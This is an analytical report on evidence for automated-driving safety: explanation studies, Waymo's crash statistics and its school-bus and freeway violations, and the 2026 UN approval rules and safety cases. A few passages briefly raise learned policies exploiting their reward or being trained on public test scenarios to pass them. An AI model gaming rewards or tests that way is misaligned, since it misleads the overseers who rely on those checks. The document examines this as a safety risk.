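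People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output but did not follow its advice more closely. Participants who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, such as overpricing an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect information overload.

Studies of game-playing agents have also had mixed results. Andrew Anderson and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people a strategy game played by a reinforcement-learning agent. Participants saw heat maps of what the agent attended to, bar charts of the rewards it expected, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

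Ho Chit Siu and colleagues (2023) gave 62 people formal rules for an agent in a game of capture the flag and asked whether the rules would keep it safe and let it finish its task. The average accuracy was 45%. Participants tended to approve whatever they read, missing faults that were visible in the rules, and those who knew formal methods were especially overconfident.

The content of a car's explanations affects both how people drive and how they rate the car. Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015) tested a simulated car that braked automatically and announced why ("obstacle ahead"), what it was doing ("the car is braking"), or both. Announcing only the action led to poor driving. Announcing both led to the safest driving but annoyed the drivers. Robert Kaufman and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives in which some explanations contained errors. The driving was identical, but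 participants who heard wrong explanations rated the car's driving ability lower. If people judge driving by the explanations, fluent explanations could lead them to overrate a car that drives badly.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found evidence of this risk outside driving. In their study, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right.

None of these experiments tested whether people could predict a driving model's path from its written reason. With Alpamayo 1.5, someone who trusted the stated direction would apparently have predicted it no better than chance.

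Readability helped with the Hangzhou traffic formula, where a reader could show with a few lines of arithmetic that a queue might never get a green light. But that reader had time, was checking for a specific fault, and was reading the policy itself. A passenger has two seconds to read a sentence that isn't the policy, with no specific fault in mind.

### Readable by construction or judged by results

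Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the standard case for readable models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product used in American courts.

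Her proposed rule is that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well. This weighs against neural controllers for traffic signals, where short formulas have matched or beaten them in simulation. The rule would not currently forbid end-to-end driving, because nobody has shown a fully readable policy that drives from camera images as well as neural networks do. It would still favour readable parts wherever they work, such as a distance rule that can overrule the network.

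The opposing view is that regulators should judge a system by what it does, because a strict requirement for readability could keep a safer car off the road. In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton asked whether people would want to ban an AI surgeon that couldn't explain itself but cured 90% of cancer patients, if human surgeons cured 80%. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) points out that medicine has long used drugs whose mechanism nobody understood, because trials showed that they worked. Human drivers' decision-making is also hard to inspect, and licensing authorities assess them by testing their driving.

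In his question, Hinton treats the cure rate as known. Measuring the equivalent rate for fatal crashes would take billions of hours of driving, which is why Mobileye's team sought a proof instead. Trials also average over the conditions that happen to occur, so the policy that brakes only for shadows could build up a good safety record in a sunny city.

Testers can expose that policy by erasing the shadow, without reading the network. But they have to think of shadows first, and they could see where to look if the policy were readable. Rudin also suggests a milder rule, that anyone who introduces a black box must report how well readable models do on the same task. A regulator could ask for that without banning black boxes. The report would probably show a large gap for camera-based driving and perhaps none for traffic signals.

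## Robotaxis with a strong safety record and broken rules

Judging a driving system by its results takes an enormous number of miles. Waymo, the robotaxi business of Google's parent company Alphabet, now has enough, having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But between September 2025 and November 2026, they repeatedly drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Both kinds of violation continued after Waymo updated the software to prevent them.

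### How the comparison with human drivers works

The crash figures come from a public data hub, where Waymo compares its record with a human benchmark. The company builds the benchmark in four steps:

1. Take police crash records and estimates of total mileage for the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, which means all roads except freeways.
2. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human record, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds one vehicle to Waymo's.
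3. Raise the number of injury crashes, because about 32% of them never reach the police.
4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

Waymo's crash data come from reports that federal rules require it to file, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The numbers below are calculated from the differences and percentages on the hub.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
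|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count. A fleet with three serious crashes could have a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, so the last interval is the widest. The intervals include no uncertainty in the human rate, which matters little statistically because that rate is based on billions of miles. They also don't account for the possibility that the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

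### What independent researchers accept and question

Waymo's own researchers did this analysis. The peer-reviewed journal article by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, describes the method, and anyone can repeat the calculation from public data.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers excluded every incident too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

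The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but Waymo's depends heavily on the human benchmark. Its cars have similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

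Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, raises two more objections to such comparisons. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that the robotaxis drive more on slower roads. Waymo's adjustment works by area, so it may not account for robotaxis using quieter streets within an area. The second objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

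Waymo's advantage over a careful driver in injury crashes is probably smaller than 82%, but only a very large error in the human benchmark would remove it. Dropping the allowance for unreported crashes lowers the human total from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. Removing half of the remaining human crashes as well, on the illustrative assumption that impaired and inattentive drivers caused them, would still leave Waymo with 47% fewer.

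IIHS is more worried about the monitoring system. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

### Why the record cannot yet settle the question of deaths

In the United States, about 1.2 people die on the roads for every 100 million miles of driving. Under the 3/n rule, which applies to records without failures, a company would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo has driven more than that, but its record isn't free of failures.

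At least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a driver then struck the motorcyclist and left the scene. Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death.

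With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the observed rate is 0.7 per 100 million miles, but the upper bound on the true rate is 2.3. Waymo would need to reach about 525 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to bring that bound down to 1.2.

Excluding crashes that other drivers caused would leave no deaths and an upper bound of 1.1. The same exclusion would also lower the human figure of 1.2, which includes deaths regardless of fault. The human figure also covers rural roads and freeways, and it counts each death once, whereas Waymo's method counts every vehicle in a crash. A fair comparison needs the rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes on the same streets. Waymo has published such benchmarks but says it doesn't yet have enough miles to use them.

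Even if Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national rate, it would have only a 52% chance of covering 271.3 million miles without a death. Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. That comparison is better evidence than the number of deaths, and it makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't prove it.

### Old miles and new software

All these figures combine data from every version of the software that Waymo has run without a driver. The company says that separating the data by version would leave too few crashes to compare, and that it uses a safety case prepared before release to decide whether a new version is safe enough. It uses crash statistics to check that decision afterwards.

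Pooling miles across software versions is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole fleet, but an old version's miles are evidence of a new version's safety only to the extent that the two drive alike. The school-bus fault appeared with a release dated 20 August 2025, so no miles driven before that date could have revealed it.

Waymo's fleet can quickly build a new injury record. Between the hub's December 2025 and June 2026 editions, it added about 100 million miles and 61 injury crashes, or 0.6 per million miles, slightly below its earlier average. Some of the added miles come from Atlanta, which the earlier edition left out. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also describes a falling crash rate. Recent versions are evidently no worse on average.

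Deaths are too rare to support a claim about the death rate of a single software release when releases are replaced every few months. The release with the school-bus fault lasted eleven weeks before its replacement began to arrive. At the pace of early 2026, the whole fleet drives about 43 million miles in that time, and even if there were no deaths, that would only show that the death rate was below 7 per 100 million miles.

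The evidence is also limited to certain roads. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026. The hub has results for five, none of which gets much snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so the 82% figure doesn't cover the roads that California later closed to the company.

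### The school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Under Texas law, drivers must stop and stay stopped while the signals are on.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo's cars already had a feature that stopped them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

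The first known case of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus was on 22 September 2025. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November an NHTSA official emailed Waymo about 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

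Education Week (2026) reports that violations continued after the recall and that the Austin district had documented 23 in total by late January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on the morning of 12 January. The car stopped for the bus, sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active, received the wrong answer and drove past. The original fault had come from the car's calculation that it was in the way. This time a person's mistake led to the same violation, so a fix to the priority feature alone could not have prevented it.

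In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete. The update was therefore not enough, though it did not necessarily make things worse, since the fleet was growing and more people were watching for violations. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the cars still break the rule, because a citation requires a camera or an officer to catch the car.

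To measure that, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met. In December 2025 it asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Human drivers also break the rule, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January.

### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov as calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Closures for roadworks proved to be one of the difficulties.

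| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives into a construction zone near Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more entries near Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May | Waymo pauses freeway rides |
| June | Waymo recalls the software in 3,871 vehicles and updates it |
| July | Freeway rides resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes |
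| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars the driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |

The account of the spring incidents comes from Waymo's report to NHTSA, as relayed by The Washington Times (2026). Waymo gives two possible causes in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The car could fail to recognise the construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

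On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. Waymo adjusted its operating area on 6 November to reduce the risk from closures, but the three incidents on 9 November still happened, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* (2026).

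California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but the department acted because of the repeated violations. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the department will lift the ban (CBS News, 2026, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

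AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that Waymo issued two recalls later in November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed lanes. Waymo still had no software fix for that problem, so it kept the cars off freeways but continued city rides. The other recall followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped as instructed, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, and then rolled forward into another vehicle. Waymo had finished updating the cars for this fault by early November.

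Phil Koopman, who also examined the braking assumptions behind RSS, links such mistakes to Waymo's move towards end-to-end AI. According to Clubic's account of his argument, a system that learns from examples can get details wrong, such as a gap between two cones, when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. That explanation fits the failures of recognition, but the school-bus and June recalls also describe a car that gave one aim too much weight relative to another. Safety penalties in training can fail in the same way, but Waymo hasn't published enough about its planner to show whether the cause is the same.

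### Few crashes and many violations

In Austin, Waymo had about 11 injury crashes in 21 million miles, 84% fewer than the human benchmark. The school district counted 23 illegal passes, about twice the number of injury crashes, in less than one school year. Both records are accurate, but the injury crash rate doesn't measure how often the cars break traffic laws.

Most illegal passes hurt nobody, because there is usually no child in front of the car. If one pass in 100 injured a child, 100 passes would add one crash to Waymo's total of 183, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%. A car could handle a rare situation badly every time and barely change an average taken over hundreds of millions of miles.

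The rule against passing a stopped school bus exists to protect children who step into the road. Waymo points out that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That is a real protection, but a car that breaks the rule relies on it alone whenever a child runs out from behind the bus.

Fixing the known incidents isn't enough to show that the software will work in new ones. If engineers replay the 19 Austin scenes with new software and the car stays stopped in all of them, the formula for a clean record gives an upper limit of 14.6% on the failure rate. That limit applies only if the 19 scenes are a random sample of future encounters, but they are the ones in which the old software failed. The update may have fixed the old cause of failure and left another, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Waymo reported in its recall filing that the update was successfully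 validated before release, but didn't describe the scenes used.

### What a guarantee for the school-bus rule would need

The first requirement is a definition of the scene. NHTSA's information request covers passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload, is loading or unloading, or is finishing, and passing one whenever its stop arm is out. A camera can detect an extended stop arm, but deciding whether a bus is "preparing" takes judgement. "Passing" also needs a careful definition, because in the incident that prompted the investigation, the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus and turned left around it.

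A checkable version could use a signal S, which is on while the red lights flash or the arm is out, and a zone Z around the bus that includes any side street leading past it:

If the car can still stop before Z when S comes on, it must stay outside Z until S goes off.

The condition about stopping is necessary because the signals may come on when the car is almost level with the bus. A car travelling at 35 mph that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 38 metres to stop. A full specification would also have to cover cars already inside Z, roads where the law exempts oncoming traffic, and a police officer who waves the car through.

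The next requirement is a bound on perception error. It would take about 30,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the car misses the signals less than once in 10,000 encounters. These would have to include low sun, rain, and buses half hidden behind lorries. Repeated encounters with the same bus at the same stop would add little evidence. If the fleet met 1,000 stopped buses each school day, a miss rate of one in 10,000 would still mean an illegal pass every ten school days on average.

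The car also has to keep track of what it has detected. In the hand-signal crash, it had detected the officer correctly but moved off when its view was blocked. A safer rule treats S as on until the car detects that the signals have gone off. The car will then sometimes wait behind a bus that is only parked, and the original fault came from trying to avoid holding up traffic.

The planner is the easiest part to prove. As with the RSS distance, a safety filter could enforce the rule, here by blocking any movement into Z while the system believes that S is on. The proof would assume reliable brakes and a correct position for the bus. If a remote assistant can override the filter, the guarantee has to include the assistant's mistakes:

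P(illegal pass) ≤ P(signals missed) + P(wrong override) + P(planner breaks the rule)

The filter can reduce the last term to zero within its model, but the other two have to be estimated from data. For example, if the cars asked for help in 1% of encounters and the assistants wrongly released the car in 1% of those, overrides alone would add one illegal pass per 10,000 encounters.

Freeway closures are harder to specify, because a closure may be a line of cones with gaps wide enough for a car, and its layout changes overnight. Excluding closures from the operating area requires knowing where they are. Keeping the cars off freeways altogether requires only a map and reliable data on each car's position, and an outside body could check compliance from the cars' location records.

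## The 2026 United Nations rules for approving automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum of governments adopted the first worldwide rules for approving vehicles that drive themselves. The rules require a manufacturer to argue in a safety case that its system is safe enough, and then to monitor the system's behavior on the road. Few of the tests have a fixed pass mark, so much depends on how an authority judges the argument and on how many people a bad system could hurt before anyone notices.

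### Two instruments and two dates

The forum, WP.29, voted on two closely matching texts because its members belong to two overlapping treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that a manufacturer that obtains approval in one of these countries can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this mutual recognition. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement.

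Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect in January 2027, the date a UN official gave the news agency AFP for the new rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected them to take effect about a month after the vote. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls the regulation a draft. It becomes law six months after the notice unless more than a fifth of the parties, or at least 13 of the 62, object. That is unlikely because those who voted were unanimous. A country that objects or opts out is not bound.

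The GTR has no comparable date. It has existed since the vote, but it binds manufacturers only in countries that write it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should start that process, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't adopt the text.

### What a manufacturer must supply

The approval authority examines the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. A safety management system is the manufacturer's set of procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and controlling design changes. It must cover the whole life of the automated system, and auditors check it. Auditors can confirm that a procedure exists more easily than they can confirm that it works. In July 2026 the experts writing the official guidance discussed a proposal to check only whether communication channels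 exist, instead of whether they are effective, as in the earlier draft. Another proposal was to check for training plans instead of expecting staff to maintain their competence, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations.

The manufacturer writes a safety case for the vehicle, showing that the system can handle the entire driving task without unreasonable risk. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer also needs evidence that the simulations are credible. Engineers can check a simulated braking test by repeating some of the stops on a track and comparing the distances. A simulated camera is harder to check, because its images have to cause the same errors in the network that real glare and dirt do.

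After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring them and report what it finds. Near misses could give an earlier warning than crashes. The European Commission tested two possible warning signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers. Following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A score of 0.883 means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, following distance ranks the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time. That is useful for comparing fleets, but following distance would be a poor alarm for single events, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms would be false. An automated car may also get into trouble in ways that human drivers don't.

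Each vehicle must also carry a data recorder. Earlier recommendations, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, call for time-stamped entries when the system switches on or off or leaves its operational design domain, and for sensor and motion data from around the time of a collision.

In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed some requirements in No. 185 that have no matching assessment instructions, and some assessments that match no requirement. Until somebody resolves these mismatches, two authorities could check the same requirement differently, or one might not check it at all.

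### Measuring a competent and careful driver

The regulation requires an automated system to be safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", but doesn't put a number on that level. Under the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase. They may compare the system with a reference driver, examine its behaviour in particular situations, or combine several approaches. The guidance doesn't favour any of these options.

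UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane-keeping, contains a reference driver. This imaginary person needs 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds more to start braking. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 7.6 m/s². Suppose the driver is travelling at 20 m/s when a car cuts in at a steady 12 m/s. The gap shrinks by

9.2 m before braking + 4.3 m while braking builds up + 2.2 m at full braking = 15.7 m

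The reference driver avoids a crash if the gap is at least 15.7 metres. An automated car that starts braking after 0.3 seconds needs only 8.9 metres. If a car only has to match the reference driver, a manufacturer could get approval for one that crashes when the gap is 12 metres, although a quicker system would have stopped in time. The model also does not cover junctions, roadworks or a police officer's hand signals.

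Crash statistics cover every situation, but they describe the average driver, because nobody has mileage figures for careful drivers alone. A new system also has no crash record when its manufacturer applies for approval.

Judging behaviour avoids both problems but requires a list of situations and a correct response to each, which is difficult to draw up. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that in May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the new definition would oblige a car to respond to insects, and they postponed the question.

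The choice of method can decide whether a manufacturer passes. One with a record like Waymo's, of few injury crashes but repeated school-bus violations, could pass an assessment based on crash statistics but fail one based on behaviour.

### A safety case for one hazard

In a hypothetical example, an automated city bus travels at 30 km/h, and standing passengers may fall if it brakes harder than 1.5 m/s². With a response time of half a second, the bus needs 27 metres to stop at 1.5 m/s² and 13 metres at 4 m/s². A policy trained by reinforcement learning may learn to approach obstacles fast and brake late because this saves time. The hazard is that passengers fall in a hard stop that the bus could have avoided.

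The main claim of the safety case is that the bus never brakes harder than 1.5 m/s² for a stationary obstacle that its sensors report at 30 metres or more. An engineer could support this claim using AMLAS, a method published in 2021 by Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York for assuring machine-learned components. Each of its six stages produces evidence for part of the argument.

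Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS for supervised learning, where developers collect labelled examples before training. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data by acting, and the states it encounters depend on what it has learned. Calum Imrie and colleagues adapted the method in 2025 as AMLAS-RL, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. For the bus, the evidence about data must be about the simulator, and the evidence about learning must cover the reward.

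The argument is that 1.5 m/s² is enough if the policy brakes in time, that the policy does so in simulation, and that the real bus behaves like the simulated one. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Late braking is the main cause of avoidable hard stops | Records of falls on existing buses | A sensor's false alarm can also cause a hard stop |
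| Requirements | 30 metres is enough for a gentle stop | The stopping distance of 27 metres | With a response time of 1 second, the bus needs 31 metres |
| Data | The simulator includes the situations on the route | Comparison with recordings from the route | Roadworks can change the route overnight |
| Learning | The reward does not favour late braking | The reward formula and training records | The policy may exploit the reward in an unexpected way |
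| Verification | The policy brakes too late in fewer than 1 in 73,000 approaches | 219,000 random simulated approaches, none failed | The result applies only to the simulator |
| Deployment | The real bus responds like the simulated one | 300 matched stops on a test track | 300 stops can miss a rare difference |

If the bus approaches 200 such obstacles a day, it meets 73,000 in a year, so the verification result implies at most about one avoidable hard stop a year, with 95% confidence. Collecting the same evidence on the road would take one bus three years. Simulation is faster, but the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. If the real brakes respond half a second later than the simulated ones, the bus can't stop gently within 30 metres, and none of the 219,000 clean runs would reveal it. The track tests would probably catch a delay that is always present, but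 they could easily miss one that occurs only when the brakes are hot.

A safety filter that limits the bus's speed near obstacles would allow a proof to replace the simulated runs. The proof would still depend on the same response time and braking force, so the track tests would matter just as much.

An authority reading this safety case would have to decide whether 300 stops are enough, a question that AMLAS makes explicit but doesn't answer.

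### Learning in use, explanation and proof

The UN rules are technology-neutral. They set performance requirements and leave the design to the manufacturer, so a readable distance rule and an end-to-end network must meet the same requirements. Siddartha Khastgir welcomes this approach in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), because common requirements spare developers from having to meet differing national ones.

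Governments are still discussing whether that is enough for end-to-end driving. In October 2026 Japan warned that such systems give little insight into their decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. It proposed listing the issues, then discussing possible requirements specific to these systems, and only then amending the rules. The group responsible for the second phase has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts, so any new requirement to make such systems explainable could be years away.

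Systems that keep learning in use pose a different problem because approval applies to a particular version of the software. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that the carmakers' association OICA supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software relevant to approval must itself be subject to approval. On that view, a car that retrained itself every night would need a new approval each time. In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested that authorities instead audit how a company manages its data, models and changes, so that they would not have to approve each model update. The safety of an update would then depend on the quality of the tests the company has promised to run, as it does under the FDA's change plans for medical devices. The second phase will also consider thresholds for updates and the adaptation of software parameters.

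Formal proof has a smaller role. A manufacturer could use a proof, such as the one for the RSS following distance, to support a claim in its safety case, but the simulation, track and road tests would still be required.

### Why the rules have few pass marks

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft avoids a single performance metric.

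The EU had already taken this direction in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which set rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The Commission's stated reason is that automated driving systems are too complex for performance tests alone, so manufacturers also need to document that their systems are free of unreasonable risk.

Testing alone could not show that a system meets the same regulation's indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes 30 million hours without a death. EU approval under this regulation has been limited to small series, which for cars means 1,500 of a type per year. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would need about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours.

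A shorter test with a pass mark can check particular skills, such as braking for a pedestrian. But if the scenarios are public, a developer can train the network on them until it passes, without learning much about how it handles a slightly different scene. A fixed list of scenarios would also have to suit every vehicle from a slow shuttle to a motorway lorry.

### The objection that the public becomes the test

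If no test before approval can establish the rate of rare crashes, that rate is first measured on public roads, where pedestrians and other drivers bear part of the risk without having been asked.

Suppose a manufacturer claims one serious crash per million hours of driving, but the true rate is ten per million. On average, the second serious crash will come after 200,000 hours. If the claim were true, the chance of two or more crashes in that time would be only 2%, so two crashes are a strong warning that the claim is wrong. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take 200 days to drive 200,000 hours, while a fleet of 10,000 would take two days.

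The large fleet reveals the fault sooner but does much more harm afterwards. If the manufacturer needs 60 days to find and fix the fault and leaves the cars on the road, the small fleet causes 0.6 further serious crashes on average, and the large fleet causes 60. Monitoring therefore protects people only if the fleet starts small or the authority can stop it quickly.

The EU's small-series limit had this effect, whatever its original purpose. The Commission now plans changes that would allow unlimited production, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). The Commission had already amended the regulation in March 2026 to bring automated valet parking to the mass market, as ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* (2026) reports. Parking is a sensible place to begin because the cars move slowly, which leaves more room for error than a robotaxi has in city traffic.

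Regulators can reasonably answer part of the objection. A manufacturer needs its safety case, audit and test results before approval, so the road is not the first test. A pass/fail test would miss the same rare faults, and without monitoring nobody would be looking for them afterwards. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party behind the rules, told AFP that they were not a compromise on safety. The motoring federation FIA is more cautious. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

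The reply is a convincing case against relying on pass/fail tests alone, but it doesn't show that approval should come without a fleet-size limit that rises as evidence accumulates.

Mutual recognition adds to the concern because a manufacturer can apply to the more lenient of two authorities and sell in the other's country as well. Authorities may reach different conclusions from the same safety case, whereas laboratories measuring the same braking distance should get the same result. The guidance document should reduce differences between authorities. The plan is for WP.29 to adopt it in March 2027, some weeks after No. 185 is due to take effect.

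### The United States and Great Britain

The United States voted for the GTR but can't simply copy it, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which the law requires to be objective. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the test procedures must be objective too, so that a manufacturer can make sure its vehicle complies. Unlike a braking distance, "competent and careful" doesn't meet that condition, at least until somebody turns it into measurements. An auditor's opinion of a safety case would also be difficult to fit into such a standard. In March 2026, the agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving.

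NHTSA has introduced something close to a staged release for vehicles that need an exemption from existing standards, for example because they have no manual controls. An exemption can come with an operational authorisation that matches what the system can do now. The manufacturer can begin with a small, low-speed service in one area, and NHTSA can widen or change the terms later. This could limit the harm from an undiscovered fault, but it doesn't apply to an automated car that already meets every existing standard.

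NHTSA otherwise relies heavily on evidence gathered after deployment. It received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. By July 2026, its follow-up on crash reports, including those involving driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls.

Great Britain, which takes part in the UN system, has also passed its own law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle needs authorisation under the Act before it may legally drive itself. It must be acceptably safe and have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The separate legal test would be useful for a fleet that rarely crashes but repeatedly breaks traffic law, for example by passing stopped school buses where that is illegal.

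The Act also requires the government to issue safety principles. These must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers (the UN's phrase is "competent and careful") and to make roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. The second aim is easier to measure because crash records can show whether roads are getting safer, although separating the effect of automated vehicles from other causes would still require care.

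The government's draft principles of June 2026 do not make explainability a separate principle. They therefore do not exclude a network for being unreadable, provided that its developer can show that it drives safely, much as Geoffrey Hinton would want. The disadvantage is that, after a crash, the recorder may show that the car detected a pedestrian at 30 metres and started braking a second later, but not why it waited. Investigators could still look for the cause by erasing objects from the recorded scene, as researchers did with Alpamayo. They would need the original camera images and the exact software version, so a rule on what manufacturers must keep could help them more than a general principle of explainability.

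## Human supervision as a legal duty and as a task

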